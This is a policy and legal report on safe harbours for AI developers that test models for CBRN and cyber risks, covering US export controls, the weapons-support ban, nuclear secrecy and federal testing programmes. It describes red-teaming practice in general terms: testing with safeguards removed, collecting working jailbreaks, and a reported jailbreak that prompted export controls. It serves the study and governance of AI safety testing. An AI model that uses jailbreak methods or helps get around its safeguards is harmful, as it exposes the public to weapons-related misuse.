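# Legal safe harbours for companies that evaluate AI national-security risks

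## What a national-security evaluation is and what a safe harbour can protect

Companies that build large AI models run national-security evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause large-scale harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. To find out whether a model can help with a weapon, testers have to try to get that help from it, record what it produces, and show the results to someone who can judge whether they would work. Those acts can fall under US laws on exports, secrecy, weapons and computer crime, even when the tester acts in good faith. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a person or company from specified legal consequences for specified conduct if they meet its conditions.

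The problem became more pressing in 2025. That summer, four leading developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) reported that their best models often did better than human experts in biology (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*). In October, OpenAI complained to the White House about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", including export controls, and asked for general authorisations that would let AI companies test for CBRN risks without applying for a licence each time.

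### One evaluation from start to finish

Evaluators have to choose a question before they write any prompts. For CBRN weapons, the usual question is how much the model adds to what a person could already find in the scientific literature, technical manuals and internet archives, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This added help is called "uplift". One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its critical level at "meaningful uplift" to an expert developing a highly dangerous new threat, or a significantly lower barrier for an unskilled person pursuing a known one. The framework doesn't quantify either, and it scored zero for that in the 2025 assessment. Official guidance on how to evaluate uplift is still in draft, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology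 (NIST) is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027. Anyone who wants the law to protect "proper" evaluations will therefore have trouble finding an agreed description of one.

Biology is a good example because Bloomfield and colleagues describe how the work is done. The team usually combines biosecurity experts with red-teamers, who try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model as an attacker would. They go through the stages of making a biological weapon and write tasks for each. Anthropic's tasks, for example, include short-answer questions on weapons concepts and long conversations about ideas and designs. In others, the model has to design a pathogen sequence and draft the matching laboratory protocol, or engineer a harmless organism as a stand-in for a new threat. This first step produces a testing protocol and a bank of prompts. The team also needs reference answers to mark the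 short-answer questions. These files can be sensitive even before the model has produced any output.

Next the team runs the prompts. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what gets through. Testers can learn little from a refusal about what the model is able to produce, so they often want a version with those safeguards turned down or off. They also test with the safeguards on, to see how easily they can be bypassed with a prompt known as a "jailbreak". This step leaves transcripts and a collection of working jailbreaks. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a model trained only on public data can still produce combinations and insights that no single source contains, so the transcripts may include information that isn't available in a library.

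Then experts grade the answers. Some work for the developer, the company that built the model. Others are outside evaluators, meaning contractors, researchers or institutes that test a model they did not build; Bloomfield and colleagues name Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights. The pool of experts is small and many are not US citizens, so showing them controlled information in a US office can count as a "deemed export". A stricter way to grade is a human uplift study, which compares what people achieve with the model against a suitable baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* favours this method because catastrophic events are hard to measure directly. Grading produces scores and written reasons. The reasons can be the most hazardous documents in the file, because an expert who explains why a step in a protocol would fail also reveals part of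 how to fix it.

The developer's staff write a report on what the model can do and how easily its safeguards fail. If the results are bad, engineers retrain the model or tighten its filters, often using the troubling transcripts, and the team tests again. The developer then decides whether to release the model. The file began as a collection of possibly controlled information about pathogens, but by this stage it is also evidence of what the company knew about its product and when.

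Sharing is formally the last step, but it happens throughout the evaluation. Contractors need the protocol to run their part. Government testers may get the model, the results or both, and the developer may publish a summary at release. Each transfer gives someone else a copy and creates messages and access logs.

A cyber evaluation follows much the same course. The one difference that matters legally is that the model itself searches software for flaws and tries to exploit them. The records therefore include attack code that may work on real systems and logs of every command the model ran. If a target turns out to belong to someone who never agreed to the test, the testing itself may have done harm.

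### The government's part in late 2026

Federal testing in the United States is voluntary and runs through two channels. The older one is a small centre at NIST, part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre is industry's main point of contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. An interagency taskforce, announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, connects it with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments,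 the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health.

Five developers are known to have testing agreements with the centre. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, when the centre said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's policies (Burg, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*). The May agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers may provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, so government testers can avoid refusals as a company's own team does.

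The centre is struggling. It gets $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and standing.

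The second channel dates from 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may help choose those partners. Under the order, none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

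The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside check, and that no criteria exist for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessing. This criticism is hard to test against practice because the framework is not public. An official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished it but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), and it was still unreleased on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The NSA has a key role in the programme, but DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part.

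The order offers little to a company worried about its legal exposure. Its terms for government access, which cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and nondisclosure, have some value, but it lifts no export control and creates no defence to any criminal statute. Under Section 5(c), it also creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a company could not sue on the order alone if an agency mishandled its results. The classified measuring process covers only cyber abilities, so it does not change the legal position of a biology evaluation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists more probing questions about red-teaming results as a possible new exposure for companies that join. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains further assurances.

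Events in June also raised some doubt about how voluntary the review is. Anthropic had given the government early access to its new model, Fable 5, and had worked with officials on the risks. On 12 June the Commerce Department nonetheless imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the more powerful model behind it. Anthropic had 90 minutes to cut off all foreign nationals. It could not tell them apart from US citizens, so it shut off access worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The law firm HSF Kramer, which sets out this chronology, concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out of the review. That is true, but Anthropic faced the controls even though it had cooperated. According to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, the trigger was a jailbreak that another company had found and reported to officials who had taken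 no part in the earlier evaluations.

At the end of September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It includes independent audits and internal controls. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing it and that Trump called it "morally binding". More auditing means more outside evaluators handling the records described above.

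### Four questions that define a safe harbour

People use "safe harbour" for very different rules, so two people can agree that one is needed while wanting opposite things. To understand a proposal, we need to know who it protects, for what conduct, from which law, and on what conditions.

Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal answers all four. It would protect approved organisations when foreign specialists take part in biosecurity evaluations or in fixing the problems found. The laws are the two sets of US export rules: the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), for goods and information with both civilian and military uses, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), for military ones. The conditions might include limiting foreign participants to people from low-risk countries, screening staff, keeping evaluation records for government review, and undergoing periodic audits.

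An open letter signed by more than 350 AI researchers and advocates in March 2024, described in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, also called for a safe harbour for evaluation. But the letter sought to protect outside evaluators, and its proposal was partly modelled on the protection that software companies voluntarily promise to researchers who probe their products. Even if a developer got everything Bloomfield and colleagues ask for, it could still threaten an outside researcher with a lawsuit. The researcher could also break export law even with every developer's permission.

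The third question, about the law, has a second layer, because there are several ways to take the force out of a legal rule:

- An exemption makes an act lawful without the licence it would otherwise need. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposed exception for biosecurity testing is an example.
- An immunity is a promise in law that nobody will prosecute or penalise an act. A statute barring prosecution of a laboratory for anything it learned in a registered test would create one.
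- A non-enforcement policy is an agency's statement that it will not act against certain conduct. The Justice Department has one on charging people who look for flaws in ordinary software in good faith.
- A liability shield limits lawsuits over harm that a product causes. The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy recommended safe harbours alongside new liability rules for software, as NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) notes.
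- Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would preempt state safety laws for frontier AI for three years, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*.
- Confidentiality restricts who may see or use information. The nondisclosure terms for government access under Executive Order 14409 belong here.

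These differ a good deal in strength. With an exemption in hand, a company has broken no rule and needs nobody's forbearance. A non-enforcement policy leaves the prohibition standing. The agency can withdraw the policy, and it does not by itself stop a private plaintiff or a state prosecutor. Confidentiality does not change the legality of anything; it only lowers the odds that a hostile party learns of it. Preemption is the odd one out, since by itself it has no conditions for a company to meet. A developer that never ran an evaluation would benefit as much as one that ran fifty, unless Congress attached duties to the bargain. (The June draft does attach some, including transparency reports from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.)

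### Testing, reporting and later harm

Suppose a developer's evaluation shows that a new model gives real help with a toxin. The company tightens the safeguards, tests again, judges the result good enough and releases the model. A year later, someone gets around the safeguards and uses the model to hurt people. This raises three separate legal questions. Did the company break the law by running the test, for example by showing the transcripts to a Canadian chemist? Can a regulator or a plaintiff use the evaluation report against it? Does it owe the victims anything? A safe harbour can protect the act of testing, the report of the findings, or the company from claims over harm the model later causes, but protection for one does not imply protection for the others.

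The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department office, found the same division when it asked the public about AI accountability. Only a small minority of the comments discussed safe harbours. A number of those supported protecting researchers, and perhaps some auditors, who try in good faith to evaluate AI systems. Some doubted that companies should have a safe harbour from liability for harm their systems cause. NTIA also raised a possible safe harbour to help companies share safety information with each other. The sample is small and more than two years old, but the pattern makes sense given who bears the losses.

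If the government exempts a genuine test from licensing, it gives up some control over sensitive information, though conditions such as screening and audits can reduce this loss. No injured person loses a legal claim unless the test itself caused the injury. The Federation of American Scientists has asked Congress for protection in this first category, a safe harbour for research on generative AI platforms.

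Protecting the report has greater drawbacks, because the report is evidence. A company that knows its findings won't be used against it has less reason to avoid looking for risks or to write about them vaguely. But a regulator may then be unable to act on the clearest warning it gets, and victims may be unable to prove what the company knew. The Fable 5 episode shows why developers care about this protection. One reported jailbreak led to a worldwide shutdown within days of the model's release. Because the report came from another company, the episode shows that the government has a power it could use to punish developers for their own candour, but not that it does so.

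If the law protects a company from claims over later harm, the people its model injures bear the loss. Supporters of such protection usually make it conditional on good conduct, and an obvious condition is that the company test its model properly in return for limits on what plaintiffs can recover. An argument for the first kind of protection can then be used to justify the third. The Future Society, a policy group, warned in its comment to NTIA of "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability. The two protections also require different judgments from the government. Officials need to know that a test was genuine and its participants suitable before they exempt it from export licensing. Excusing a company from paying victims because it tested requires someone to decide whether the testing was any good, and the federal guidance on measuring uplift is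 still out for comment.

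## Export controls on what a test reveals

A developer can break US export law without sending anything abroad, because a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same office can count as a deemed export. The conversation could fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, or the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers. Officials designed both sets of rules for a known sender passing a known document to a known recipient, and an AI evaluation fits that pattern poorly.

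### How a conversation becomes an export

The EAR's term for controlled information is "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of proprietary knowledge about producing certain dangerous viruses and toxins. The ITAR's term is "technical data", which is the same sort of information about military articles, including biological agents designed or modified for military purposes. Neither definition depends on where the information came from, so the same rules apply to a missile schematic in a leaked document and one in a chat window. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* says the schematic poses the same risk in either place.

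Much of an evaluation file probably falls outside these definitions. A score, or a note that the model failed a task, doesn't normally help anyone produce a pathogen, and information that isn't "technology" is generally not subject to the EAR. The transcripts, reference answers and graders' written reasons are more difficult, because a correct and detailed answer to a question about production is more or less what the rules define as technology.

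The developer must also work out which set of rules applies, because the EAR does not cover items that the State Department exclusively controls. According to Just Security, classifying a piece of information typically takes an expert hours. A transcript is especially hard to classify in advance because nobody knows what it contains until the model has answered. The first person to read it may also be a foreign tester.

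Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a person "releases" technology by letting a foreign person inspect it or by exchanging it with them orally or in writing. A release inside the United States is a deemed export. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways a release can happen. Giving the same technology to a US citizen in the United States is not an export.

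The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* exclude green card holders, refugees and people with asylum from the term "foreign person". Two Canadians on the same team can therefore have different legal positions if one holds a green card and the other a work visa.

The EAR and the ITAR also count nationality differently. The EAR treats a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR (22 C.F.R. § 120.50) treats it as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. If a British biologist gave up Chinese citizenship twenty years ago, showing EAR technology to her is an export to Britain, while showing her ITAR technical data is an export to both Britain and China.

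Remote work adds ordinary exports to the deemed ones. Emailing a controlled transcript to a contractor in London is an export, regardless of who opens it. The EAR lets a developer store an unclassified file on many foreign servers without exporting it, if the file stays encrypted from sender to recipient and meets certain technical standards. The allowance doesn't cover access, so once a foreign expert decrypts the file and reads it, the developer has released the contents.

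### Why confidential results stay controlled

Both sets of rules exclude information that is already public. A model's answers may still be controlled, even though developers train their models largely on public text, partly because the answers can go beyond that text and partly because of how the exclusions work.

Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the EAR treats information as published if the public can get it and is free to pass it on. A confidential test report doesn't qualify because its circulation is restricted. In Just Security's reading, a single answer from a public chatbot doesn't qualify either, because it goes to only one user. The ITAR exclusion for the "public domain" is narrower. It depends on listed channels such as bookshops, public libraries and university research that is ordinarily published, so a fact from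 an open website may meet the EAR standard but not the ITAR one.

Another exclusion covers information that arises from fundamental research, but under the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, it applies only if the researchers intend to publish that information. It does not cover controlled information that researchers are given to do the work. An evaluation team could probably rely on the exclusion for a paper describing its methods and scores, but could not use it for the reference answers it gave a foreign grader at the start or the transcripts it withheld as too dangerous to publish.

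Perversely, a developer could take unclassified results outside the EAR's technology controls by posting them on its website, yet need a licence to show the same file in confidence to one foreign virologist. Nobody recommends posting hazardous findings, but they stay subject to the controls because responsible evaluators keep them secret.

### The ban on supporting weapons programmes

The EAR contains a separate prohibition that has nothing to do with the nationality of the person reading a file. Under eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, no US person may, without a BIS licence, "support" the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" such work. For nuclear explosives the ban applies only to work in or by certain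 countries. (Nuclear weapons information has a secrecy regime of its own, called Restricted Data.)

An older, narrower text on GovInfo (2011) covered services that a person knew "will directly assist" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) introduced the present wording. It also made clear that the ban applies even when the items involved are not subject to the EAR, so publishing a result would not remove this problem.

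It is unclear whether the ban covers a US citizen who gets a model to describe steps towards a biological weapon in order to test whether it can. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, because testing a model is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. The text gives them some support, since a person has to know that their work may help a weapons programme, and in an honest test there is normally no such programme. Still, "may assist or benefit" is a low bar, the section has no exception for AI evaluation, and BIS has not said publicly whether the ban applies. A cautious employee might reasonably ask BIS for a public answer.

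Companies are cautious because of the penalties. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the EAR, and the Arms Export Control Act, which authorises the ITAR, both allow up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each wilful violation. Civil penalties don't require wilfulness. Under the 2018 Act they can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and Commerce raises the dollar figure with inflation. The ITAR maximum is now above $1.2 million per violation. Commerce can also revoke a company's licences and bar it from exporting, which could cost a business with customers around the world far more than a fine.

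### One file and four readers

Suppose a US developer tests a new model and obtains a confidential file of biological results, some of which count as controlled information. Four specialists in its San Francisco office need to read the file: a US citizen, a Canadian, a Briton and a South African. South Africa is not in the Australia Group, a 43-member body that coordinates export controls against chemical and biological weapons. None of the three foreigners has a green card or has ever held another nationality.

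| Reader | If the file is EAR technology | If the file is ITAR technical data |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No licence, because this is not an export | No licence, because this is not an export |
| Canadian | Usually no licence, because Canada is in the Australia Group | DDTC authorisation |
| Briton | Usually no licence, because the UK is in the Australia Group | DDTC authorisation |
| South African | BIS licence, unless an exception applies | DDTC authorisation |

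Canada, the UK and Australia have special exemptions under the ITAR, but these do not extend to controlled information about biological agents. The developer therefore needs permission to show the Canadian and the Briton a file that it could show them freely if the file fell under the EAR. For the South African, the developer might look to an EAR exception called GOV, which covers transfers for official use to foreign government agencies and international organisations that work with the United States or an ally on biodefence or counterproliferation. A specialist employed by a private company would not normally qualify.

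Under the EAR, a team drawn from the United States, Canada and Europe can often work without a licence. Export controls mainly obstruct testing when the team includes specialists from elsewhere, or when material might be military enough to fall under the ITAR. Such material is hard to avoid in a test about weapons. A careful developer would probably restrict a doubtful file to US persons until somebody had classified it under the export rules, which would delay the work even if the team turned out not to need a licence.

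Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a first authorisation from either office can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish an evaluation within weeks. If a company applied for a licence on the first day of a four-week test, the decision could easily arrive after the model's release. One round of testing might also need several authorisations, from both offices and for different people. If the results are bad, the engineers who repair the safeguards may need to see controlled material too.

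Developers can partly avoid licensing delays because BIS and DDTC can both issue authorisations that last for years and cover repeated transfers to named foreign parties. A company that uses the same outside experts for every model could apply once instead of waiting for a new authorisation each time. This works less well for a specialist recruited at short notice, or for results of a kind that the application did not describe, and much of the point of testing is to find unexpected results. The figure of a month or more is also an estimate, and Bloomfield and colleagues don't count the tests that licensing has delayed or narrowed.

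### Guidance and a narrow exemption

Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel proposed two remedies in December 2025. The quicker one is guidance from BIS and DDTC. It would confirm that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve US national security and explain which licences developers and evaluators should use, including multi-year ones. They also want fast review of evaluation-related applications, with guaranteed response times, and a statement from BIS that a genuine evaluation needs no licence under the weapons-support ban.

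The other remedy is the safe harbour itself, a licence exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR, so that approved organisations need not seek permission each time. The authors suggest requiring biosecurity protocols in addition to the conditions already described (low-risk countries, staff screening, record-keeping and audits). They also suggest that the agencies address chemical, radiological and nuclear evaluations at the same time, since developers usually run these tests together.

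How much the exemption would achieve depends most on its country condition. If "low-risk" means roughly the Australia Group, almost all the gain would come from the ITAR half, because many transfers to those nationals already need no licence under the EAR. The South African in the example would still have to wait. A longer list would make the exemption more helpful, but the government would give up more control. Bloomfield and colleagues leave the list to the agencies.

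No licence exception applies to the weapons-support ban for chemical and biological weapons, so a new EAR exception for sharing test results would leave that ban in place unless BIS also rewrote the section. The guidance would therefore still be needed alongside the exception to deal with the ban.

Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House for general authorisations for safety work on CBRN "and other sensitive domains" with "vetted personnel". In the request, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, suggested that BIS and DDTC could instead confirm that companies don't need such authorisations.

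This is a much looser proposal. Lehane does not specify who would do the vetting or which countries the personnel could come from, and he proposes no record-keeping or audits. The request also covers "safety work", which is broader than evaluation. It does not mention the weapons-support ban, so the agencies could grant everything OpenAI asked for on exports without resolving a US tester's personal exposure under that ban. The request is a single bullet point in an eleven-page letter mostly about electricity and infrastructure, which may explain the omissions. But in the next bullet, which asks for immunity for child-safety testing, Lehane offers strict containment and protocols cleared by the Justice Department or a similar body, so OpenAI evidently knew how to attach conditions to such a request.

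Neither BIS nor DDTC is known to have adopted either remedy. In late 2025, Just Security called the lack of authoritative guidance on model outputs a "policy vacuum". In mid-August 2026, the weapons-support rule still had no exception for AI evaluation. Commerce's one major step between those dates, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, made foreign participation harder.

### When the model itself does the exporting

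Export law can be a reason to test as well as an obstacle to testing. If a released model gives a foreign user export-controlled information, that may be an unlicensed export, and the most likely exporter is the company that runs the model.

The argument depends on who counts as the exporter. Under the EAR, this is broadly the person in the United States who has the authority to decide on and control the sending of the item. A user abroad is the recipient, so they cannot be the exporter. According to Just Security, the most defensible reading is that the developer is the exporter when it also operates the model, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to install. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the developer may still be liable if a user tricks the model with a jailbreak. Models that people download and run themselves raise different questions.

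The best evidence that testing an AI model could produce export-controlled information comes from the Law Reform Institute, which employs two of the exemption proposal's three authors. The institute tested publicly available models from four leading US developers on several categories of the Munitions List, the ITAR's catalogue of military articles. An expert helped judge the answers, having previously analysed for DDTC whether items fell under the ITAR. Every model produced information that would likely count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards.

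That result is striking, but it is a proof of concept. The institute did not build anything to check that the answers were accurate, and outsiders cannot repeat the work because it has kept the categories secret to avoid providing a roadmap. The judgment on whether the answers were legally "technical data" was an expert's opinion, not a ruling by DDTC. The tests also provide little evidence about how often ordinary users receive such answers, or about biology in particular.

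If the legal reading is right, no filter can reliably tell whether an answer needs a licence before the model gives it. That depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about, and on whether the answer has already been published. Blocking every topic on the control lists would exclude large parts of aerospace, manufacturing and computing, and could send users to foreign models with fewer restrictions. Just Security therefore recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for the rest. It also recommends that officials consider whether foreign models already give the same answers.

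Bloomfield and colleagues see this exposure as useful, because a company that could be liable for what its model reveals to foreigners has a reason to find out what the model can reveal. They want the agencies to strengthen that incentive and remove the obstacles to testing. Their reasoning holds for civil penalties, because civil liability doesn't depend on what the company knew and so the company gains nothing by not testing. But criminal liability requires wilfulness, so the incentive to test is strongest for a company that intends to fix what it finds. A developer that releases a model after reading a worrying transcript will find it harder to plead ignorance than one that never ran the test.

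The same exposure exists inside the company before release, because foreign staff often use early versions that lack the final safeguards and could accidentally draw out controlled information during ordinary work. Universities, national laboratories and defence contractors already manage this kind of risk with "technology control plans", which combine access controls, staff screening and training, logs and audits. Such a plan reduces the risk of a violation but doesn't replace a licence. A developer that has one would already meet several of the conditions in the proposed exemption.

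### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the government controlled access to the models themselves. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an individual licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including through deemed exports, to any destination or "any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

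Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies over sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national, including those in the United States.

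Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's foreign employees, and it affected them immediately. The order did not cover green card holders, but an engineer on a work visa could not lawfully use the company's two newest models without a licence. The restriction lasted two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote again on 26 June to exempt Anthropic's foreign staff, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees.

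The exemption covered only Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, and Fable 5 is the version with strong safeguards. So for four days, until Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could work on the less protected version without a licence but not on the more protected one. During those weeks Anthropic was training a new filter to stop the jailbreak that had prompted the order. Any foreign specialist would have needed a licence to use Fable 5 for that work.

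Foreign testers were in a worse position. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The operative sentence of the 12 June letter had no exception for safety testing, so a British government tester needed a licence just as an ordinary customer in Britain did. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also covered cyber defenders from international partners. The 26 June exemption did little for any of them, because Anthropic described the organisations that regained access as American.

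That second letter is the closest thing so far to the exemption that Bloomfield and colleagues want. It let approved organisations involve foreign staff without individual licences, after Commerce had judged that suitable safeguards were in place and Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards. But Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of organisations "at any time", which made the permission too precarious for a testing programme that takes months to plan.

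The episode also exposed a gap in the December 2025 proposal, which deals with controlled information about biology. Even with every permission it recommended for showing transcripts to a British expert, a company could still have needed a licence to let that expert use the model. An exemption drafted today would have to cover access to the model as well as the test results.

Commerce may not have had the power to require such a licence. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The industry has relied on these opinions. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. Representative Liccardo asked in *Letter to Commerce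 Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before it controls an emerging technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". A user who sends a prompt and reads the reply never sees the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that a determined user can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, a technique called distillation. But people can also, with difficulty, reverse-engineer source code from a finished program, and the EAR does not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

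On this view, Commerce's case is strongest for a developer's own foreign staff, because engineers who handle the weights probably do receive technology. It is weakest for outside testers who only send prompts, since they would be exposed only if a particular answer contained controlled information. The June letter did not rely on that theory. It was aimed at the models and identified no controlled item that their answers would help anyone make.

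A court could have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, partly on the ground that it exceeded the department's authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have little left to decide. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic had held that data in June, it might have been able to cut off foreign nationals without shutting down the models for everyone. Having the data would make a future order easier to obey, and foreign testers could be among the few users affected.

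Foreign testing has since become less certain, perhaps for reasons unrelated to export law. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the UK institute pre-release access for testing, although similar US organisations had it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access either. The June controls had ended by then, and there is no public sign of new ones on Mythos 5.1. But the government does not publish "is informed" letters, so outsiders might not know if there were any.

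## Nuclear secrecy and weapons offences

Export controls limit who may receive information about a weapon. For nuclear weapons, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also treats the information itself as secret "Restricted Data", even if a private citizen worked it out from library books. One American can therefore commit a crime by telling it to another. The federal laws against biological and chemical weapons mostly punish people who handle dangerous materials or help others make weapons, so an honest evaluator who works only with text faces much less legal risk under them.

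### How public facts can become secret

The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the term as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are information that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The definition still applies if the information came from public sources or if the person who produced it never had access to a government secret.

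Lawyers call Restricted Data “born secret” because it is classified from the moment it exists, whether it comes from a weapons laboratory or an undergraduate. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that most government information, by contrast, becomes classified only when an official decides that it should.

A language model usually answers a nuclear question by combining facts from many published sources. Under the Energy Department's classification rule, published in the Federal Register (2018), two unclassified facts may make a classified statement when combined in a particular way. A large collection of unclassified facts may also merit classification because of how they were selected and arranged, or because the collection is so complete. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information, so a tester can't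 assume that an answer is safe because something similar is on the internet.

The rule also has limits that probably exclude most of a nuclear test file from classification. Officials presume that basic physics and chemistry, the general effects of nuclear weapons, and general descriptions of how to produce nuclear material are unclassified. They presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data. Before they classify anything new, they must consider how widely known it is and whether it would help terrorists or a potential adversary. They can't classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to.

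Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information. They must do so in writing, and the department then has to publish a notice of the decision. The government seems to have used this power very rarely. An article from the Federation of American Scientists calls the policy "constitutionally questionable" and gives 2001 as the most recent case.

If a cabinet secretary has to sign a decision before private information becomes Restricted Data, a model's answer is not secret when it first appears, which fits badly with the idea that nuclear information is born secret. The rule does not address the case where a model reproduces a design that the government classified decades ago. A prosecutor could argue that such a design was already Restricted Data and needed no new decision.

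### Which acts are crimes

Title 42 of the U.S. Code contains the main offences:

| Act | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Life in prison |
| Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or secure an advantage for a foreign nation | 10 years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
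| Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Life in prison |
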